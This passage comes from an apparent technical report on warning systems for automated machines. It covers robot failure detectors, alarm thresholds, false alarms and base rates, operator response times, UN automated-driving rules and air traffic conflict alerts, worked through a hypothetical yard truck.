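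Even the limit on false alarms failed when conditions changed. With the crumpled towel or the new colour, an alarm level set under normal conditions sometimes made the system flag nearly every run, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues could reduce these false alarms by collecting successful runs under each new condition, but an operator who meets a condition for the first time has no such runs.

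*SAFE* instead trains a small classifier on both successes and failures. Its input is the numbers that the neural network that controls the robot computes just before choosing a movement. In simulation, these numbers often moved into the same region when the robot was failing, even across different tasks. The classifier adds less than a millisecond per step, so it is fast enough for a real robot.

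The researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures in each of 13 tasks on a real robot arm and kept three tasks out of the training. On the familiar tasks, a failed run scored higher than a successful one 87 percent of the time. On the new tasks, this fell to 64 percent, compared with 46 and 52 percent for adapted versions of two of Xu and colleagues' novelty measures. In simulation, the average for new tasks was 78 percent. On three of the five benchmarks, the system gave more false alarms on new tasks than its guarantee allowed, because its alarm threshold was set using familiar tasks.

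*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), a direct successor to *SAFE*, addresses changed conditions. It adds clutter and extra objects to the scene, rewords the instructions, and lets the robot try again. It uses these runs both to train the classifier and to set the warning level. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the hit rate with the positive predictive value (the share of warnings that concern a real failure). π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA are robot programs.

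| | Alarm on every run | *SAFE* | Rajaprakash and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The new method beat the old one in every row. But on the real robot with π0, an alarm that sounded on every run would have scored higher than either method. About 58 percent of those runs failed, as calculated from the score of 0.73, so a constant alarm was right more often than not. The methods' scores are also averages over nine warning levels, and a single well-chosen level might do better. Even so, these detectors are not yet dependable on a physical robot in unfamiliar conditions.

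### How much time these warnings give

Many of FAIL-Detect's alarms came at the moment of failure, such as when a block slipped out of the gripper or the robot dropped a hammer. Such an alarm is a warning only if the harm comes later.

The evidence for earlier alarms comes mostly from simulation. In *SAFE*, a person watched recordings of failed runs and marked when they would have stepped in, and the classifier often raised an alarm before then. With one robot program, it caught 40 percent of the failures after the first step. The robot had done almost nothing by then, so the classifier may have been detecting that the task was too hard for the robot, which would still be useful for an operator to know.

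Timing can also make a detector look better than it is. In the simulator used for most of these tests, a successful run ends as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed run continues until the time limit. A detector that only counted seconds would therefore separate the two perfectly. *SAFE* prevented this by comparing runs at the same length.

A newer method, *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026), was 79 percent accurate on nine simulated tasks and on average raised the alarm 47 percent of the way through the longest permitted run. If that run lasts 40 seconds, the alarm comes after about 19 seconds, which is too late if the robot dropped the glass after 15. Studies also calculate this percentage differently. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) averages only over the failures the detector caught, so a detector that catches one failure early and misses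 all the others gets an excellent result. *SAFE* counts every missed failure as if the alarm had come at the end.

The conformal rule can account for the lead time, in seconds, that an operator needs. For each recorded failure, the designer notes the highest score the system reached at least five seconds before the failure, and sets the warning level from those scores. The limit of *k*/(*n* + 1) then applies to failures without at least five seconds' warning. Someone still has to decide when each failure happened, which isn't always clear. The people who labeled the recordings for *SAFE* found that a robot that froze halfway through a task sometimes recovered and sometimes stayed stuck.

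## Setting the threshold for a warning

The conformal rule sets the warning threshold from the share of hazards a company is prepared to miss, however many false alarms result. A designer who wants to limit both kinds of error also needs to know how rare the hazard is, how serious each error is and how often operators act on a warning.

### Trading misses for false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how well any observer, human or machine, can tell a signal from background noise. Suppose the hypothetical yard truck gives every situation a danger score. Dangerous situations score higher on average, but their scores overlap with those of harmless ones, because a shadow or a worker walking alongside the truck can also look risky. In the simplest version of the theory, the scores of harmless and dangerous situations follow two bell curves of equal width. The system's sensitivity, written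 *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations.

The threshold cuts through both curves, and the system warns about everything above it. The hit rate is the part of the "dangerous" curve above the cut, and the false-alarm rate is the part of the "harmless" curve above it. So

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. A hit rate of 75 percent with a false-alarm rate of 25 percent gives a *d′* of 1.35. Rates of 99 percent and 1 percent give 4.65.

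Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Neither changes *d′*. Only a better predictor or better sensors can reduce both errors at once. If operators complain about false alarms, the designer has to find out whether the threshold is too low or the predictor is too weak.

### When hazards are rare

Suppose one in every 10,000 situations the truck checks is dangerous, and the truck has a hit rate of 99 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A million situations then include 100 dangerous ones, of which the truck catches 99. The other 999,900 are harmless, and the truck gives a false alarm in 9,999 of them. The positive predictive value, the share of warnings that concern a real hazard, is

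99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1 percent. If the truck checks 500 situations per shift, the operator gets about five false alarms every shift and a real hazard once in 20 shifts.

For at least half the warnings to be true, false alarms must not outnumber hits. That allows at most 99 false alarms in 999,900 harmless situations, or about 1 in 10,000. The designer could reach that rate by raising the threshold, but the truck would miss more hazards. The table shows what the two bell curves predict for a *d′* of 4.65.

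| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | False alarms per million situations | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 82% | 100 | 45% |
| 0.001% | 65% | 10 | 87% |

To keep the 99 percent hit rate with only one false alarm in 10,000, the truck would need a *d′* of about 6. These figures are rough because they depend on the extreme ends of the curves, where real scores seldom follow a bell shape, so a company would have to measure its own rates.

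When Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba wrote *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997), radars had become cheap and reliable, and engineers had built collision alarms for cars with high detection rates and low false-alarm rates. Their analysis showed that a collision could still be quite unlikely when an alarm sounded, because the base rate of collisions is so low. In a review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley attribute the neglect of many alarm systems to designers who ignored the base rate when they balanced false alarms against misses.

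Collision warnings can sound far more often than collisions occur. *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 9)*, a literature review by Smith and Zhang (2004), cites an estimate that a driver has a rear-end collision about once in 25 years. In a field test of a forward-collision warning, the first 15 drivers got about 1.5 alerts an hour. At that rate, someone who drives for an hour a day would hear nearly 14,000 alerts for each collision. An industry guideline recommended less than one nuisance alert a week, but even one a week adds up to 1,300 in 25 years. Near misses also deserve an alert, so the proportion of useful alerts is higher than these figures suggest, though probably still small.

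Other industries have had the same trouble. Stanton and Baber, in *Comparing Verbal Media for Alarm Handling*, cite a 1991 finding that as few as 1 percent of alarms in power generation and manufacturing were genuine. The rest were a mix of false alarms and messages confirming what staff already expected.

### Weighing the two errors

A designer can calculate a threshold from the costs. Let *p* be the predicted risk, *H* the cost of the harm, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *r* the probability that a warned operator averts the harm. Without a warning, the expected cost is *pH*. With one, it is

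*p*(1 − *r*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*C*,

which adds the harm the operator fails to avert to the cost of a false alarm if there was no hazard. Warning is cheaper when this is less than *pH*, which simplifies to (1 − *p*)*C* < *prH*. The system should therefore warn when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *rH*).

Suppose the harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so *H* = 1,000 and *C* = 1. If operators avert half the harms they are warned of, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2 percent. If they avert only a tenth, the threshold rises to 1/101, or about 1 percent.

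With a threshold of 0.2 percent, the weakest warnings the system gives are false 499 times out of 500, but most hazards score much higher than the threshold. On the truck's two curves, this threshold gives a hit rate of about 95 percent, and about 6 percent of the warnings are true.

The rule resembles the negligence formula that Kraus and colleagues adapted, which compares the burden of a precaution with the expected loss, but it also accounts for the chance that the precaution fails. Under this rule, one truck needs different thresholds for different harms. If the predicted harm is a scraped trailer, which is only 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at *r* = 0.5 is 1/11, or about 9 percent.

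The rule also needs a real probability rather than an arbitrary score. Of all the situations the system rates at 0.2 percent, about 2 in 1,000 should turn out to be dangerous. A company needs thousands of recorded cases to check this. The estimate should also account for where the truck is. The same blurred shape on a camera may justify a warning beside a busy loading dock but not along an empty fence, because people are much more likely to be at the dock.

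*C* is easy to underestimate. Nadler, Young and Fisher point out in *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses* that a bus driver who brakes hard for a false alarm can injure passengers. In their illustration, a false alarm can also lead to the bus hitting a pedestrian. They assume 100 miles of driving with 10 real threats and 100 harmless situations, and a cost of $2 million per collision. The probability of a collision is 0.1 percent when the system warns of a real threat, 10 percent when it misses one and 1 percent when it gives a false alarm.

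| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 2 | $456,000 |
| Middle | 1 | 3 | $278,000 |
| Low | 0.1 | 20 | $439,800 |

With these figures, turning a miss into a hit saves $198,000, and each false alarm costs $20,000. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as it adds fewer than about ten false alarms for each miss it prevents. Going from the high threshold to the middle one adds one false alarm and prevents one miss. Going from the middle threshold to the low one adds 17 false alarms and prevents only 0.9 of a miss, so it costs more than it saves.

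### When operators have stopped responding

Under the cost rule, the truck should warn its operators less often if they ignore its warnings. A warning that nobody acts on has no benefit, so the threshold should rise as *r* falls, and if *r* is zero, no warning is worth sending, however certain the forecast. On the truck's curves, raising the threshold to match a fall in *r* from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces false alarms from about 1,500 to 460 per million situations and lowers the hit rate from 95 to 91 percent.

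This saves operators some bother but protects very few people. With a hit rate of 91 percent and *r* at 0.1, warnings prevent only about 9 of every 100 harms. The company needs to find out why operators don't respond, or have the truck brake by itself.

A low threshold produces many false alarms, and people who have heard many false alarms tend to act on fewer warnings. In *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors when working with imperfect automation*, Schuler and Yang combined 68 data points from eight research reports in which people did another task while an alarm system watched for problems. The participants couldn't check whether an alarm was true. They acted on 45 percent of alarms on average, with a range of 0 to 98 percent. For each 10-point rise in the percentage of alarms that were true, compliance rose by about 8 points. Schuler and Yang note that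 this fits "probability matching", in which people respond to about the same proportion of alarms as they expect to be true.

This effect can greatly change the choice of threshold. The next table gives the total cost per million situations for the constructed truck, again with *H* = 1,000 and *C* = 1. In the middle column, operators always avert half the harms they are warned of. In the last column, *r* equals the share of warnings that are true, as if operators matched probabilities perfectly.

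| False-alarm rate | Cost if *r* is always 0.5 | Cost if *r* matches the share of true warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60,500 | 109,000 |
| 0.1% | 54,000 | 92,900 |
| 0.01% | 58,900 | 62,800 |
| 0.001% | 67,500 | 43,600 |
| No warnings | 100,000 | 100,000 |

If *r* is fixed, the best of these settings has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. If *r* depends on how often the warnings are true, the strictest setting is best, even though it misses more than a third of the hazards. In that case, the most sensitive setting is worse than having no warnings, even though it catches 99 percent of the hazards.

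Reapplying the cost rule whenever *r* changes would not solve the problem. In the matching case, a company that kept measuring *r* and recalculating would settle at a threshold of about 0.7 percent, where operators avert 14 percent of the harms they are warned of and the total cost is about 88,000, twice that of the strictest setting. The rule counts only the cost *C* of each false alarm itself, but false alarms also make operators less likely to act on every later warning. To find the better setting, the company would have to try thresholds that the rule rejects and measure what operators do.

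Perfect matching is probably too pessimistic for the truck, whose operator can look through its cameras before deciding. Nadler and colleagues suggest an opposite effect, in which drivers who trust an alarm because it rarely sounds falsely may become complacent, making a miss more likely to end in a collision. Neither column includes this effect. If it is strong, the strictest setting loses some of its advantage, because it has the most misses.

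### How accurate a warning system must be

Wickens and Dixon (2007) looked for a minimum accuracy below which a warning system isn't worth installing. They reviewed 16 studies that compared people using an imperfect automated aid with people working without it. They scored 35 comparisons by whether the aid significantly improved or worsened performance, and fitted a line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70 percent accuracy, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 63 to 77 percent.

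Rein, Masalonis and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Separation Management* (2012), using 12 studies and 34 comparisons. They used the size of each effect rather than its statistical significance, because significance depends heavily on the number of participants. Their line crossed at 65 percent correct, close to the earlier result, but the interval was much wider, from 39 to 72 percent.

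Even that interval makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people perform worse, and both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Without those two, there would be no crossover to estimate. Most participants weren't experts in the task, and only one study involved air traffic control. Rein and colleagues warn that experienced controllers already perform so well that an aid with 80 or 90 percent accuracy might make them perform worse.

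They found no reliable link between how much an aid helped and either its hit rate or the share of its alerts that were true. The share of true alerts may still matter. It was never below 23 percent in the studies that reported it, so none of them tested anything like the truck's 1 percent. The aid with 23 percent helped people considerably, but in an artificial visual search task with students.

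Later work supports the general pattern but does not establish the exact accuracy at which an aid begins to help. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people an aid that was right 60, 85 or 96 percent of the time. The two more accurate aids improved people's ability to tell signals from noise, but the 60 percent aid did not. Bartlett and McCarley also report that, in recent studies, people with an aid fell well short of the best performance possible with it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes one way a poor aid can do harm, which is that people keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75 percent accurate even when they would do better to ignore it.

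### How easy silences inflate accuracy

A company has to decide what to count before it applies any minimum. A truck that never gave a warning would be right in 99.99 percent of the situations in the constructed yard, while the truck that warns is right in only 99 percent.

Rein and colleagues encountered this problem in Conflict Probe, software that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead whether two aircraft will come too close. A conflict means the aircraft are less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. Controllers generally thought the program gave too many false or unnecessary alerts, and the FAA wanted to know whether an improved version was accurate enough to show on the main radar display.

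FAA engineers had tested the program on recorded traffic from the Washington and Chicago control centres. They shifted the recorded times of aircraft to create conflicts, since controllers resolve most real ones before they happen. For Washington, they counted every pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other, about 17,000 in all. Many of these pairs were never close enough to worry a controller, yet the engineers counted a correct result each time the program gave no warning about one.

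Rein and colleagues therefore calculated accuracy in two ways, once including all the cases where the system correctly gave no warning and once excluding them. The table gives the best result for each centre, using a strict yes-or-no definition of a conflict.

| | Washington | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct silences | 96% | 95% |
| Accuracy without them | 19% | 24% |
| Share of alerts that were true | 20% | 25% |

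Suppose a program catches 90 of 100 conflicts, gives 360 false alarms and is correctly silent 10,000 times. It is right in 10,090 of 10,460 cases, or 96 percent, if the correct silences are counted, but in only 90 of 460, or 20 percent, if they are left out. Adding another 10,000 pairs of distant aircraft would raise the first figure to 98 percent without changing the alerts a controller sees.

So the same program was far above or far below the 65 percent crossover, depending on which figure is used. The experiments behind the crossover don't show which figure is the right one to compare, because they also used different definitions of a correct silence. Rein and colleagues recommend asking controllers which encounters are close enough to matter, and giving the program credit for a silence only when the silence gives the controller useful information. The yard truck could be scored the same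 way, by counting only situations that an experienced operator would have looked at twice.

The share of alerts that are true avoids the problem because it doesn't count silences. It also showed the engineers' progress for Washington, where the improvements had cut false alarms from nine per true alert to four. But it doesn't count misses, so a buyer would have to ask for the hit rate as well. It also changes with the base rate. If shifting the aircraft made conflicts more common than in ordinary traffic, a smaller share of the alerts would be true in service.

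### Which way to err

Many designers prefer too many warnings to too few, and weighing the harm of a missed hazard against the burden of a false alarm gives them some support. When someone could die and checking a warning takes only a glance at a screen, even a small risk justifies the glance. The operator can also correct a false alarm by checking it, but nothing prompts a check when the system misses a hazard.

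False alarms can have some value. Nadler and colleagues cite the argument that drivers would never learn what the alarm means without them, because real collisions are so rare. In one survey they describe, 43 percent of drivers had received collision warnings when they saw no risk of a crash, but only 21 percent disliked the false or unnecessary warnings. Many of those warnings may have concerned something the driver could see, such as a pedestrian near the road, and people tolerate such warnings better than alarms with no visible cause.

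Operators' tolerance for false alerts can decline over time, however. Smith and Zhang describe short pilot tests in which drivers thought false alerts were fairly infrequent, even at about five alerts an hour. In the longer field test, drivers tended to call the system unreliable, though it gave only 1.5 alerts an hour. A threshold that operators accept in a short trial may therefore be too low for long-term use.

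False alarms also add up across machines and hazards. An operator who supervises ten trucks, each with five false alarms per shift, gets 50 per shift, and while she checks one truck she isn't watching the other nine. The fiftieth false alarm probably does more harm than the first, although the rule uses the same *C* for all of them. If the designer adds a second type of alarm to each truck, with its own 1 percent false-alarm rate, the number of false alarms roughly doubles.

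In the constructed truck example, the argument for many warnings is weak at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A rate of 0.1 percent would give a lower total loss even if *r* stayed at 0.5, and *r* would be unlikely to stay there when 99 percent of warnings were false. The argument is stronger where hazards are common, or where an operator can dismiss a false alarm in a second without looking away from anything important.

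A designer can sometimes reduce false alarms without missing many more hazards by adding a second check, as Anthropic does with the two-stage filter in its coding agent, Claude Code. Suppose a truck warns only if a camera and a radar both detect a hazard, and each has a 99 percent hit rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate. If their errors are independent, both detect 98 percent of hazards, and both give a false alarm in 1 situation in 10,000. If hazards are also present in about 1 situation in 10,000, about half the warnings are true. But heavy rain could cause errors in the camera and the radar at the same time, and the second check would then remove far fewer false alarms than calculated.

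A system can also avoid false alarms by waiting for more evidence, because some apparent hazards disappear when a pedestrian stops or a car turns off. According to Jones in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, the longer a collision-warning system waits, the fewer unnecessary alerts it gives, but the less time the driver has to find the hazard and respond.

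## Deciding how early to warn

How long a system can wait for more evidence before warning depends on what must still happen to prevent the harm. The software must recognise the hazard, the warning must reach the operator, the operator must respond, and the machine must slow down or turn. All of this has to fit between the moment the hazard becomes detectable and the moment it would cause harm.

### The truck's time budget

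Suppose an obstacle comes into the hypothetical yard truck's sensor range, 60 m ahead. At 8 m/s, the truck will reach it in 7.5 s. The software takes 0.6 s to detect the obstacle and forecast a collision, and the radio link takes 0.2 s in each direction, for a total delay of 1 s. The operator needs 5 s to look at the screen, work out what is wrong and press the stop button.

| Step | Time | Distance covered |
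|---|---|---|
| Prediction and transmission | 1 s | 8 m |
| Operator's response | 5 s | 40 m |
| Braking to a stop | 2.7 s | 10.7 m |
| Total | 8.7 s | 58.7 m |

The truck stops 1.3 m short of the obstacle. If the operator took 7 s instead, the truck would cover 64 m before the brakes came on, so it would hit the obstacle at full speed.

For a sensor range *d*, speed *v*, braking *a* and delay *t*, the longest response that still avoids a collision is

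*d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*) − *t* = 7.5 − 1.3 − 1 ≈ 5.2 s.

The truck takes 2.7 s to stop, but braking uses only 1.3 s of the 7.5 s because a vehicle that brakes steadily covers half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time.

On a slippery surface that limits braking to 2 m/s², the longest safe response time falls to 4.5 s. If the operator takes 5 s, the truck hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. To allow for a 7 s response on dry ground, the company could fit sensors with a range of 75 m or lower the truck's speed to 6.6 m/s. Lowering the speed is probably cheaper, and it also makes any collision that still happens less severe.

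### How long people take to respond

The 5 s is the least certain figure in this budget. Most measurements of human response come from automated cars, which issue a take-over request when they need the driver to resume driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average take-over times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was measured from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

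The average was 2.72 s, close to the three seconds the operator in Tempe took after an earlier alert. But the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s. To find out why they varied, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions from the same study.

| Condition | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
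| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Able to expect the request | −0.54 s |
| A request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second take-over, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, expected requests, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, even in studies that compared people aged about 20 with people aged about 70.

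Drivers holding a device take much longer to respond than drivers using a fixed screen, partly because they have to move their hands back to the controls. In earlier experiments, Zhang and co-workers found that this movement took longer than noticing and understanding the request to take over. In their statistical model the effects multiply, so holding a device lengthens the take-over time by about 26 percent whatever the urgency. That adds about 0.6 s to a typical response in an urgent situation (from 2.15 to 2.71 s) and about 0.9 s in a calm one (from 3.4 to 4.3 s).

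None of this applies directly to the truck's operator. A driver can feel the car move and see the road, whereas a remote operator may first have to find the right camera view. But the operator has no steering wheel to return to and may only have to press a button. The company would have to time how quickly its own operators respond, preferably late in a quiet shift.

### Why an average is a poor guide

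Most take-over times are fairly short, but some are much longer, and these slow responses lead to the collisions. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), lists an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 s on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 s. In the yard truck, an average response from such a driver would prevent a collision, but any response longer than 5.2 s would not. If the individual times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for data with a long tail of high values, about 26 percent of responses would be too slow, and 5 percent would take longer than 7.8 s. To stop in time in 95 percent of cases, the truck would need a sensor range of about 81 m.

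Conditions that slow drivers' average response also make response times vary more. Across the studies that reported both, the correlation between the average and the standard deviation was 0.82. Zhang and colleagues warn that they can't determine from their data how likely a crash is or what lead time is safe, because an accident may involve a driver who is asleep.

The published averages probably understate how long people take to respond in service. A participant who never reacted has no take-over time, so the average leaves out the worst cases. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and people are about a second faster the second time. A truck operator may get one real warning in 20 shifts, and so has little chance to improve with practice.

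The studies could also overestimate how long drivers need to take over, because nearly all of them used driving simulators, where nobody can get hurt and drivers may feel less need to hurry. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of only 1.14 s from 1,143 take-overs that four vehicle manufacturers had recorded. But the manufacturers' drivers were probably trained to watch for trouble, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly an ordinary owner who is reading would take over.

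### Why people take longer when they have longer

The lead time itself increases take-over time the most. Zhang and colleagues quote figures from an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton for the four lead times that experimenters used most often. The last column is the difference.

| Lead time | Average take-over time | Time left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
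| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Drivers given 7 s of warning took nearly three times as long to respond as drivers given 3 s, but still had about twice as much time left. Zhang and colleagues favour the explanation that people don't react as fast as they can unless they have to. When drivers have more time, they check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take the wheel.

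With the extra time, operators usually respond better. Several studies found that drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered violently. A short take-over time can therefore result from a late warning, and a designer who chooses the warning with the fastest responses may be choosing the worst one. Response times also depend on lead time, so a measurement at one lead time doesn't hold at another. If the yard company doubled its sensor range and warned earlier, its operators would probably respond more slowly, and the company would gain less than calculated.

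Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over in the current situation, then add a buffer. They estimated the buffer from ten studies by subtracting each study's take-over time from its recommended lead time. The average buffer was 6.00 s, more than twice the average take-over time of 2.65 s. The recommended lead times ranged from 5 to 15 s. Experimenters commonly allow 7 s, but drivers given that much time in one well-known experiment were still poorly aware of their surroundings.

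The 6 s figure is somewhat uncertain. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended lead time was at least as long as the longest one the researchers had tried, so those studies show that more time was better within the range they tested, but not where the benefit ends. One study that recommended 15 s raises the average, and without it the buffer would be about 5.3 s. The buffer also includes the time for the manoeuvre, which on a motorway may be a lane change through traffic. The truck's operator has 1.5 s left after a 5 s response, which is enough only because she just has to stop.

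Liang and colleagues hypothesize that outcomes get worse again if the lead time is too long, but leave this for others to test. Some evidence supports it. Huang and Pitts report that drivers can mistake an early takeover request for a false alarm because they look up and see nothing wrong. In an experiment with a 60-second countdown, people took over after 19.8 s on average. That did no harm with 40 s left, but someone who gets used to responding slowly may not notice when a request is urgent. Preferences also vary. In one study, elderly drivers preferred 45 s of warning to 15 s.

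### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for when automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else, must ask the driver to take over. When the system knows in advance that it will have to hand over, for example at a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop the car before that point if the driver does nothing. When something unexpected comes up, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must wait at least 10 s after the request starts before it begins to stop the car, except after a severe failure.

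The 10 s is a minimum wait and doesn't guarantee that the danger is 10 s away. If a lorry sheds its load 50 m ahead, the car has to deal with that by itself.

The regulation also addresses distraction by requiring any built-in display that the driver is using for something else to switch off as soon as the request begins, according to the copy of its introduction on the industry portal MarkLines. But the car can't switch off a phone in the driver's hand, which is the distraction that delays drivers the most.

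In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted broader rules for automated driving, which cover even cars with no driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists manufacturers' main duties. A manufacturer must show, through simulations and tests on tracks and public roads, that its system is at least as safe as a competent human driver and poses no unreasonable risk. It must also run a safety management system, record data in the vehicle, and keep monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use.

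In an article of 8 July, Connected Automated Driving expected the rules to take effect about a month later, but an official of the UN working party told AFP that he expected January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The official's date is probably more reliable.

The new rules take a different approach from a fixed 10 s. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, than on strict pass-or-fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal for guidance on testing the fallback, which would have manufacturers explain which scenarios they chose and why they tested that many. The proposal dropped earlier references to numbers of users and to statistical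 methods for choosing a sample size.

The evidence supports this flexibility, since no single lead time fits every driver and road. But the flexibility also makes it easier to present weak evidence as sufficient. For example, a manufacturer that tested 20 alert volunteers could report an excellent average and learn almost nothing about the slowest 5 percent of drivers.

### Warnings from beyond the sensors' range

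An amendment to Regulation 157 that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). At that speed a car travels

(130 / 3.6) × 10 ≈ 361 m

in 10 s. If the driver doesn't respond and the car then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 163 m, so the request has to start 524 m before the point where the car must have stopped. Few car sensors can reliably recognise an obstacle on the road at even half that distance.

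A warning that early has to rely on information about things the car's sensors can't yet detect. A map shows where the motorway ends, and Uber's test car gave its only timely alerts when it was about to leave the area its map covered. A weather service can forecast heavy rain, which the software's specification may rule out. Other vehicles can report a queue around the bend, and Zhang and colleagues recommend communication between vehicles as one way to give drivers more time.

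The yard truck can do the same. Its map could mark the blind corner by the loading dock and the crossing where visitors walk in from the car park. At 8 m/s, a caution 120 m before the corner gives the operator 15 s, twice what the sensors allow. But a map shows only where trouble is likely, so the truck would give the same caution whether or not anyone was behind the corner. It would also give no caution at a blind corner created by containers stacked since the map was last updated.

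### Two minutes or twenty

American air traffic controllers have worked with both short and long lead times. Conflict Alert predicts conflicts two to three minutes ahead and warns the controller who is watching the radar and talking to the pilots. The User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) warned of conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead, and of aircraft entering restricted airspace 40 minutes ahead, according to Aviation Today (2002). The longer horizon for airspace makes sense because restricted airspace doesn't move, so only the aircraft's path is uncertain.

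An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 8 nautical miles a minute. Twenty minutes before a conflict with another aircraft, it is 160 miles from the conflict point, and a turn of about 2 degrees moves its path there 5 miles to the side, the minimum horizontal separation. Two and a half minutes before the conflict, it is 20 miles away and needs a turn of 14 degrees for the same shift.

However, a forecast gets less certain the further ahead it reaches. If the wind along the route is 24 knots stronger than forecast, the aircraft will be 1 mile from its predicted position after two and a half minutes and 8 miles from it after 20. An 8-mile error can mean that a predicted collision is really a safe pass, or the reverse. URET used flight plans, wind forecasts and each aircraft's performance to reduce this uncertainty, but a pilot or controller might still change the plan in the meantime. Rein and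 colleagues examined 20-minute alerts and found that, even in the best results, only a fifth to a quarter were true.

A false alert 20 minutes ahead does less harm than one two minutes ahead if it goes to someone with time to examine it. URET's alerts went to a second controller, who assists the one at the radar. In its instructions for controllers, *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, the FAA treats URET as a planning tool and tells them to evaluate each alert and act early. If the same alerts appeared on the main radar display, they would have to be correct more often.

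URET is no longer a separate system because the FAA has built its functions into ERAM, the main computer system of its centres for high-altitude traffic. ERAM also runs Conflict Alert, so the agency has kept both lead times.

### Warning in stages

A graded warning combines an early, quiet message with a later, insistent one. Regulation 157 requires a simple version, in which the take-over request intensifies within 4 s if the driver hasn't responded.

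Grading can also separate likely hazards from merely possible ones. With the truck's two bell curves, a threshold that gives 1,000 false alarms per million situations catches 94 percent of hazards, and one that gives 100 false alarms catches 82 percent. The company could use the lower threshold for a yellow mark on the screen and the higher one for a loud alarm. The operator would hear a tenth as many false alarms, and nearly half of the loud alarms would be real. But 12 of every 100 hazards would get only the yellow mark, which she might not notice.

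Some evidence suggests that an early stage helps. Drivers who could expect a take-over request, because it came on a schedule or they could see traffic or weather building up, responded 0.54 s faster. People with more time also tend to manoeuvre better, so a caution that makes an operator look up early should improve her later response.

Some evidence counts against warning in stages. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots watched for conflicting traffic while doing a flying task, and a three-level alert helped them no more than a two-level one. People may also mistake the early warning for a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues' large collection of studies can't settle the matter. They left out experiments in which drivers received two signals at different moments, because nobody could tell which signal the drivers had responded to.

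An early warning stage helps an operator who waits for the alarm before acting only if it uses time in which the system would otherwise have been silent. Suppose the yard truck shows a yellow mark as soon as it detects an obstacle at 60 m, then waits 2 s before it sounds the alarm. An operator who doesn't act on the mark has 3.2 s left when the alarm sounds, instead of the 5.2 s an immediate alarm would have given her. If the mark makes her expect the alarm and react half a second faster, she is still 1.5 s worse off.

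The truck has no such time once an obstacle is in range, but it has some before that. It could show the caution from its map 120 m before the blind corner and sound the alarm as soon as its sensors detect someone. The operator would already be looking at the right camera when the alarm sounded. But the truck may pass the corner 40 times a shift and show the caution every time, and she may have stopped looking by the end of the first week.

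## Presenting warnings, and how operators respond to them

Whether operators keep paying attention to warnings depends largely on what followed earlier ones. They learn from experience how much to trust an alarm and how safe they are when no alarm sounds. Designers can influence both judgments through the number, wording and sound of warnings.

### Compliance and reliance

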